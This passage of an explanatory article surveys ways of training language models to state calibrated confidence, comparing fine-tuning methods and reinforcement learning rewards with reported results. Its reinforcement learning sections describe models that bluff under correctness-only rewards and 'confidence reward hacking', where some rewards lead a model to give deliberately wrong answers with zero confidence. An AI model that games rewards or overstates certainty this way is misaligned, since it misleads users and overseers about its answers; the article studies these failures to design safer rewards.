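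The format of the labels mattered as well. In another version, GPT-3 learned to express its confidence with five labels. The researchers used arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than "low" and "high". This version scored 0.127 on multiplication and division, better than the constant, but a weaker 0.290 on questions with several answers. A simple statistical model that knew only the operation, the number of digits and the number format scored 0.297 on those questions, so GPT-3 may have just been recognising ones that looked hard. It beat the simple model more clearly on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177).

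### Teaching hedges or teaching emphasis

Lin and colleagues also found that putting 50 labelled examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) used this method to compare two sets of examples. The first set included a hedge such as "I think" wherever GPT-3 had given the right answer a probability below 50%. The second included an emphatic phrase such as "I'm sure" wherever that probability was above 50%. The remaining examples in both sets had no added phrase.

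On 100 trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. Its accuracy was almost the same with emphatic phrases (about 80%) as without them (79%). Training a model to hedge when it is unsure therefore looks more promising than training it to be emphatic when it is sure, but the evidence is weak. The best hedge had an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and misplaced phrases, of 0.56, and the best emphatic phrase had 0.53, compared with about 0.45 for random guessing.

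The position of the phrase had a larger effect. Accuracy was 63% when GPT-3 wrote the phrase before the answer and 80% when it wrote the phrase after it. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so opening with "I think it's" can change the answer.

### The model's own rating

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, got their labels by asking Google's Gemini 1.0 models to mark their own work. They sampled four answers to each question. They then showed the model the question and one proposed answer, and asked whether it was true or false. The confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to those two words:

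confidence = P("True") ÷ [P("True") + P("False")]

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.15, its confidence is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The researchers corrected these figures with isotonic regression, which fits a curve to ratings and known outcomes so that a higher rating never ends up below a lower one. If answers rated at 80% are right 65% of the time, the curve lowers 80% to 65%. The researchers fitted the curve on 2,000 separate questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 1,000 unambiguous ones from AmbigQA, a set of general questions.

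The phrases come from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey described earlier. A corrected confidence of 65% becomes "probably" or "I believe", and 80% becomes "likely". The researchers capped the number of examples in each confidence range so that the most common levels would not dominate the training set.

The researchers tried putting the uncertainty phrase before the answer, after it, and within the answer sentence. Putting it after the answer gave the lowest calibration error, probably because the phrase then couldn't affect which answer the model chose. The fine-tuned models were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets. To measure this, the researchers converted each phrase back into a probability using the same table they had used to create the training data. The result therefore shows only that the models use phrases such as "likely" as the table defines them.

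The method depends on the model judging its own answers reasonably well. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, Gemini's ratings of its own answers were poor. Isotonic regression didn't improve them enough, and Chaudhry and colleagues left these questions out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate its own wrong answer highly, so these labels are least reliable on questions where a warning would be especially useful.

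### Agreement among samples: Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

FUT doesn't need a good judge, because a model only has to answer the same question repeatedly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* drew its training data from 5,654 questions in PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works, many of them obscure. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A small classifier checked the answers for contradictions, and the table of hedges supplied the wording. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning a model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

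They compared two ways of adding the hedge. In interweaving, a second language model rewrites the answer with the hedge inside it, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of *Anything Else*". The cheaper alternative leaves the answer alone and appends a stock sentence, such as "It is very likely." The results for OLMo2 13B, the largest of the three models, include two more sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA, that were not in the training data:

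| | Faithfulness: PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original model, told to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, interwoven hedge | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, appended hedge | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

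Faithfulness here is measured by cMFG, where 1 is a perfect score. Interweaving closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on PopQA, and the gain carried over to the other two datasets. It also scored higher than appending in all three models. For Tülu3 8B, the appended hedges scored 0.59, no better than a prompt that asked for hedges. Chaudhry and colleagues found the opposite, that a phrase after the answer worked best, but they were measuring calibration to correctness in different models. It makes sense for a developer to try both.

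The FUT model's score of 0.78 is only slightly higher than the 0.75 that a constant middling hedge would score. However, the model used all nine hedges, and if it had scattered the same mix over its answers at random, it would have scored about 0.63, taking each hedge at the middle of its range. Its hedges must therefore follow its uncertainty to some extent.

Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.6 points compared with the plain prompt. For someone choosing between fine-tuning and telling the model to hedge, the relevant comparison is between FUT and the second row of the table, where the loss is between 1.8 and 6.9 points. The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the text. If Roger Michell had directed a film, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed it" would count as correct.

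Such replies were common. On PopQA, 34% of the interwoven hedges were "impossible" and another 20% were "almost impossible". A user who asks who directed *Two of Us* is told that it is unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley, which sounds like a denial rather than a guess. An answer that appears in one of 20 samples is a poor guess, but it isn't impossible. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm very unsure" would express the same low confidence without ruling the answer out.

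The exact choice of phrases seems to matter little for the score. When the researchers replaced all nine with alternatives, from "highly improbable" to "definite", cMFG was 0.80. The interwoven version's largest losses relative to the original model were on questions it answered consistently, where it now sounded less sure than it should have.

### Training without confidence labels: ConfTuner

ConfTuner does away with estimated labels altogether. Li and colleagues ask a model to answer a question and add a percentage, and they check only whether the answer is right. At the point where the model is about to write the percentage, it has a probability for every whole number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner uses all of these probabilities in its loss, the quantity that fine-tuning tries to reduce:

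loss = sum over i from 0 to 100 of qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes i%, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it wrote its percentage many times. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "40%":

loss = 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.567 + 0.048 = 0.615

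Shifting the probability towards "40%" reduces the loss, and shifting it towards "0%" would reduce it further. If the answer had been right, training would have pushed the model towards "100%".

It may seem odd that a model can learn to say "60%" from examples that push it only towards 0 or 100. The reason is that it meets many similar questions and gets some right and some wrong. If it is right on 60% of them, the expected loss for stating a confidence of v is

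0.6 × (1 − v)² + 0.4 × v² = (v − 0.6)² + 0.24

which is smallest at v = 0.6. Li and colleagues prove the general result, that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The developer no longer has to decide which questions are similar, because the model does the grouping through what it has learned about them.

They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. The averages over all five were:

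| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved on average in all three models, but some individual results were poor. Qwen's calibration error on school mathematics problems barely changed, from 0.131 to 0.130. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, was 0.515, little better than chance. The largest gains came on questions similar to the training data, such as HotpotQA, where Llama's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041.

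The method needed only 2,000 training examples with one answer each. SaySelf, an earlier method that Li and colleagues compare it with, used 90,000 questions with 100 sampled answers each, or nine million answers. The trained Llama model could also express uncertainty without numbers. When the researchers asked it to do so in its own way, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted these phrases into percentages. Those percentages had an AUROC of 0.682, about the same as the model's own figures, but a higher calibration error, at 0.148.

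Li and colleagues also used the percentages to choose which of Llama's answers GPT-4o should revise. When GPT-4o revised the same number of answers, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher with ConfTuner's percentages than with the original model's.

### How the training goes wrong

#### Labels go stale

A label based on a model's answers describes the model at the time it gave them. In the birthday example, 12 of the 20 answers were 15 June, and the label was "likely". If later training makes the model give that date 18 times out of 20, each 15 June answer agrees with 17 of the other 19, and the faithful hedge is "very likely". The model may keep saying "likely" because its training examples did. Later training can also change which of the model's answers are right, which makes labels that match correctness outdated too.

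A developer can detect this by sampling again after training and comparing the new answers with the old ones. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* compared 20 answers from before training with 20 from after for OLMo2 13B, grouping them by meaning. The mix of answers changed little, and with appended hedges it changed even less than when the original model was instructed to hedge. FUT's labels therefore seem to have stayed accurate after fine-tuning. BlenderBot's labels were less reliable because the predictor had scored its original replies, and 12% of the correct ones became wrong when BlenderBot rewrote them confidently.

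Further training is a bigger risk. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest adding their method between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. The model would then be trained again after the labels were made, which could change the answers they describe. It would be safer to teach confidence last, or to make new labels after each stage that changes the answers.

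#### Group labels misdescribe easy questions

GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so a group label would attach low confidence even to "10 × 10 = 100", as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a group contains this problem and a hard one that the model gets wrong. Both are labelled 50%, and giving that confidence for each yields a Brier score of 0.25. Giving 100% for the easy problem and 0% for the hard one would yield a perfect score of 0, but training would penalise the model because neither answer matches its label.

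A developer can detect this kind of failure during training by tracking the model's loss against the labels and its Brier score against whether its answers were actually right. When the failure occurs, the loss keeps falling while the Brier score levels off or rises. Lin and colleagues saw this happen and stopped training after about 2,700 of their 10,000 examples.

#### The model repeats percentages from its training set

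Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuned GPT-3 would state "96%" only if that figure had appeared in its training labels. A developer can check whether a model is limited to the percentages in its labels by listing those it uses on new questions. This limitation also produces jagged calibration curves, with answers bunched at a few values.

The damage is greatest when the new questions are easier than the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, few labels were above 50%. Most of the questions with several possible answers called for higher confidence, and on that set the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40.7 points, compared with 16.4 after training on addition and subtraction. Varying the difficulty of the training questions should help, as should capping the number of examples at each confidence level. ConfTuner's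 loss may help too, because every example adjusts the probabilities of all 101 percentages.

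## Rewarding calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of stale labels because it scores responses the model has just written. But the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Some rules reward guessing, and others reward the model for giving a wrong answer when it could have given a right one.

### Why guessing pays

Reasoning models are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 15 June. Answering earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training pushes the model to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because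 a blank scores no better than a mistake.

Benchmarks also discourage developers from training models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such training will therefore lower a model's published scores, even if users are better off.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to penalise mistakes accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, then

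expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t. So the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while one with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

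Several exams have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold. If it were hidden, scores would depend partly on luck, because the size of the penalty would determine whether a cautious model outscored one that guesses more often.

They proposed the rule for benchmarks, but a developer can use the same points as a reward. The model then learns when to abstain, but a reader still can't tell an answer that barely cleared the threshold from one the model is almost certain of. To show the difference, the model has to state its confidence, and the reward has to depend on the confidence it states.

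### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.8² = −0.64. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

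For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model can bring the (q − p)² term down to zero by stating its true chance of being right, which leaves an expected reward of p². It can then raise the reward only by choosing an answer that is more likely to be right. Suppose 15 June has a 60% chance of being right and 3 July has a 25% chance. The expected rewards for stating these chances honestly are 0.36 and about 0.06, so the model does best to answer 15 June and say "60%". Saying "90%" instead would reduce the expected reward to 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27.

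The RLCR reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that averaging the penalised quiz over many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence. Imagine that the examiner draws the threshold at random, with low thresholds more common than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence c is above the threshold. Then

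- a right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 1 − (1 − c)²
- a wrong answer loses the integral of 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 2t from 0 to c, which is c²

These are the two RLCR rewards. A model that overstates its confidence does badly because, like a student who answers questions above their threshold, it takes bets that it will lose on average.

### When a wrong answer earns more

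The Brier score rewards honest confidence, but without the correctness term, a model could get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with probability p of being correct would receive −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless the model is certain. The model could instead receive 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "32 June", and stating 0% confidence, because that forecast is perfect.

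Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It can happen without any intent by the model, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and here a useless answer scores better than an honest attempt.

Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. One common alternative to the Brier score is log loss, under which a right answer scores ln q and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q). With a point for correctness, an honest answer earns

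p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero at p ≈ 0.648, so deliberate error wins whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the squared error in RLCR gives an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative below 50%. These are the expected rewards for an honest answer:

| Reward | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
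| RLCR | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness with doubled squared error | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness with log loss | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all four, so it beats every negative figure in the table.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

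- Greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability gives the best expected reward, as with any proper scoring rule.
- The expected reward for an honest answer never falls as its chance of being right goes up.

If a model honestly reports its probability c of being right, its expected reward is c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c). If the second condition holds, the slope of this expression is f(c) − g(c), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. By the first condition, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. To verify the last condition, a developer therefore only has to check that a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with zero confidence.

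RLCR only just passes, because a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. Any greater weight on the squared error would make the right answer earn less than the wrong one. Under the Brier score alone, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. Log loss fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero. But the failure hardly matters if the weight is small enough. For example, multiplying the log loss by about 0.19 (1/ln 202) confines the failure to answers with less than a 0.5% chance of being right.

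### Which rewards models gamed

To see whether training finds these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with 13 different rewards on four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA supplies passages that contain the answer, and HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two of the passages at random, so the model sometimes lacks what it needs. These are some of the accuracies after training:

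| Reward | Safe? | BigMath (hard) | DeepMath-103K (easy) | HotpotQA-Modified (easy) | HotpotQA-Modified (hard) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with log loss | No | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness with doubled squared error | No | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
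| RLCR | Yes | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | Yes | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

Training with the Brier score alone or log loss alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. The effect of the two unsafe mixtures varied by dataset. On DeepMath-103K, the model stopped giving correct answers altogether. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell mainly on the difficult questions. The mixture with the doubled squared error reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about two thirds of the time, accuracy barely fell.

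That pattern fits the theory, because gaming should increase the reward only where the model is likely to be wrong. The BigMath result fits less well, since the model got only a third of the hard problems right and doubling the squared error still had almost no effect. The arithmetic shows where a wrong answer would get a higher reward, but not whether training will lead the model to give one, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

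At the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which can look like an honest admission of ignorance even when the model is gaming the reward. If it did this for every question, its calibration error and Brier score would both be zero, the best possible scores. Only a drop in accuracy would show that it used to know some of the answers, and that drop may be hard to spot if the model improves on easy questions while giving up on difficult ones.

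The small amount of log loss caused no visible gaming, and results for two other small models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, largely agreed with the theory. But accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K problems still fell from 53.1% to 33.1% under the Brier–log hybrid, even though it satisfies all three conditions. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.09 under the hybrid and 0.16 under RLCR, so perhaps the incentive to attempt such problems was too weak. The conditions also describe only the best possible policy, and during training, the updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration.

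#### Choosing which way to err

Safe rewards can still differ in how they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Under RLCR, overstating or understating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward by the same amount, 0.2² = 0.04. The hybrid reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the average reward from the penalised quiz when all thresholds are equally common. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, saying "80%" lowers the expected hybrid reward by about 0.08, while saying "40%" lowers it by about 0.04. Under the hybrid, a model that can't estimate its chances precisely should therefore err towards lower confidence.

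Tan and colleagues rank their safe rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence, and heavier penalties mostly produced less overconfident models. The model trained for correctness alone was the most overconfident, since its confidence had no effect on its reward. On BigMath, both RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses were in an invalid format. A developer could choose a reward to suit the application, for instance one that leans towards underconfidence in a medical tool where a missed warning would be dangerous, as long as accuracy holds up.

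### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, and the model was given eight paragraphs that included both, one or neither of them. The model had to reason about the question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence as a percentage.

The training algorithm was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The researchers compared RLCR with the original model, with training for correctness only, and with a correctness-only model whose confidence came from a separate trained classifier. They also tested all four on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense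 and mathematics:

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness scored the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, it got 63.0% of answers right, with a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the values constant certainty would give. The same holds for its averages on the other datasets. The training made the model much better at HotpotQA, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right.

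RLCR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, down from 0.37, but a model with the same accuracy that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24. RLCR's percentages also separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69. The average probability that the correctness-only model assigned to the words of its answer separated them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but this fell to 0.60 on the other datasets.

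On those datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which was less than half that of correctness-only training but still large. The model's confidence levels could also be inconsistent. When answers can't both be right, such as two different dates for the same event, the confidence the model gives them in separate responses should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions.

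The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, though the written analysis of uncertainty also helped. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and made its responses less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the analysis barely helped, reducing its error from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who needs short responses can therefore skip the analysis and keep much of the benefit.

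#### A warm-up that cost accuracy

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, where RLCR again matched correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. In one variant, they first gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning to improve how it reasoned about uncertainty. They took the model's solutions to 500 problems and had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of the uncertainty in each.

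| | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The warm-up improved the model's confidence estimates on every measure. But on the other datasets, mostly about general knowledge, the model answered 43.8% of questions correctly after training with the warm-up, compared with 50.9% after training without it and 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages other abilities. Testing only on mathematics would have favored the warm-up without revealing this drop in accuracy.

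### Confidence bunched on a few values

Reinforcement learning can only score confidence percentages that the model writes, and most models start out using only a few. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three open models answered mathematics problems ten times each. They nearly always stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%.

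When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell but the AUROC didn't improve, and the model still used very few different percentages for each question. It had mostly replaced the values it used most often with others that better matched its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

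The cause lies in how the updates work. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any particular percentage is

probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Reinforcement learning has difficulty correcting a model's stated confidence when the model rarely tries a different figure. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, but it writes "95%" 99 times out of 100 and "60%" only once. Writing "60%" earns about 0.12 more than the average reward, but because it is so rare, the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0012. If the model used both figures equally often, the push would be about 0.03, or 25 times as strong.

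Their fix, CalibSFT, adds another round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and the target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and that response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 80% and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30%. The targets still average 60%, but the model also learns from them to tell its better attempts from its worse ones.

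Many questions were so easy or hard that all 50 responses were right or all 50 were wrong, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore drew the same number of examples for each target value, which gave the model practice with the whole scale. The model learned to state confidence from all of these responses, but learned to reason only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't learn its mistakes.

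Starting RLCR from CalibSFT reduced its calibration error from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on eight sets of mathematics problems. On eight sets of general questions, the error fell from 31.2% to 18.2% and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Starting from CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods. Average accuracy did not fall, whereas the earlier warm-up had reduced it. CalibSFT's use of only the model's own reasoning may explain the difference, since the earlier examples included text from DeepSeek-R1, but the studies also used different models and training data.

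CalibSFT was not enough by itself. Before reinforcement learning, the model's AUROC on the general questions was 0.61, below the original model's 0.66. After both stages, calibration error on mathematics was lower with finer confidence scales. It was 8.6% when the model could state any whole percentage, 12.1% when it was limited to steps of five, and 15.9% when it could say only "low", "medium" or "high".

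### Rewards based on the spread of sampled answers

Whether an answer is right or wrong is a noisy training signal for a single question, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right still counts as either 0 or 1. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graded target for every question, based on how much the model's sampled answers vary.

They sample several answers and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure the spread of the embeddings by their von Neumann entropy:

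H = −sum over i of λᵢ ln λᵢ

The λ values come from a table of similarities between the answers and add up to 1. If all the answers mean the same thing, one λ is 1 and the entropy is 0. For the 20 birthday answers described earlier (12, 5 and 3 for the three dates), if the embeddings of different dates had zero similarity, the λ values would be 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and the entropy would be about 0.94. Real embeddings of dates would be somewhat similar, which would lower the entropy.

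An entropy of 0.94 isn't a probability. The researchers turn it into one with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the entropies of a separate set of questions whose answers they have marked right or wrong. The result is an estimate of the chance that the model's answer is wrong. During training, the model sees a question with an answer it gave earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and states a figure u for the chance of error:

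reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − target|)

If the target is 40%, a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.90, and anything between 35% and 45% earns the maximum of 0.95. The plain distance between stated confidence and target works here because the target is already a probability. If the distance were measured from the right-or-wrong outcome instead, the reward would encourage the model to state extreme probabilities. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% would earn 0.6 on average, while stating 60% would earn only 0.52.

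Because the answers are fixed, the model can't give a worse one to make its confidence look better. Even the Brier score alone is safe in this setting, and Jenane and colleagues used it for comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of general-knowledge questions and also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| | General knowledge: ECE | AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC |
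|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to reason first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Trained with the entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The two rewards separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but the entropy-based reward produced much better calibrated confidence estimates. On GSM8K, the Brier reward made calibration worse than before training. Results from one model and one unfamiliar dataset are weak evidence of how well either finding will transfer.

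The target combines the two aims that developers can choose between. Platt scaling fits the overall level of confidence to correctness, but the ranking of questions by confidence depends only on how much the sampled answers vary. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in 19 of 20 samples, the entropy will be low, and training will teach the model to be confident in that answer. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only in training. In use, the model writes one answer and then one assessment. The trained adjustments are in a small add-on to the weights, so the developer can switch them off for the answer and on for the assessment.

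Other rewards depend on how well a reader can forecast the truth from the text, or on whether a listener accepts the answer.

### Metacognitive feedback for faithful uncertainty

A reward can also mainly target the match between a model's stated confidence and its intrinsic uncertainty, rather than correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to each sentence they wrote. The reward depends mainly on how closely these scores match the consistency of the model's sampled responses, with smaller terms for correct answers, calibration to correctness and the right format.

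They add a second task, in which the model predicts how faithful its own figures are. If three of four sentences have a stated confidence close to their intrinsic confidence, the actual score is 0.75. The quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted score − actual score)²

A prediction of 0.95 gives Z = 0.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75. Like RLCR, the method uses a form of GRPO, which strengthens responses that beat their group's average. When a response has above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, so the model learns most from faithful responses that it also judged accurately. Liu and colleagues expect a model that can assess its own performance to be better at improving it.

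They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness here is a revised version of cMFG, with 1 as a perfect score. The Brier score compares the model's intrinsic confidence, not its stated confidence, with whether its answers were right:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
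| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Metacognitive feedback gave the best faithfulness in both models. Its advantage over standard reinforcement learning was clearest for Qwen3-8B, where the standard method worked on PopQA (0.75) but failed on several other datasets. On PopQA, the trained models' stated confidence followed their intrinsic confidence at both low and high levels. It therefore seems unlikely that they scored well by always stating a middling confidence, which can also work on measures of this type.

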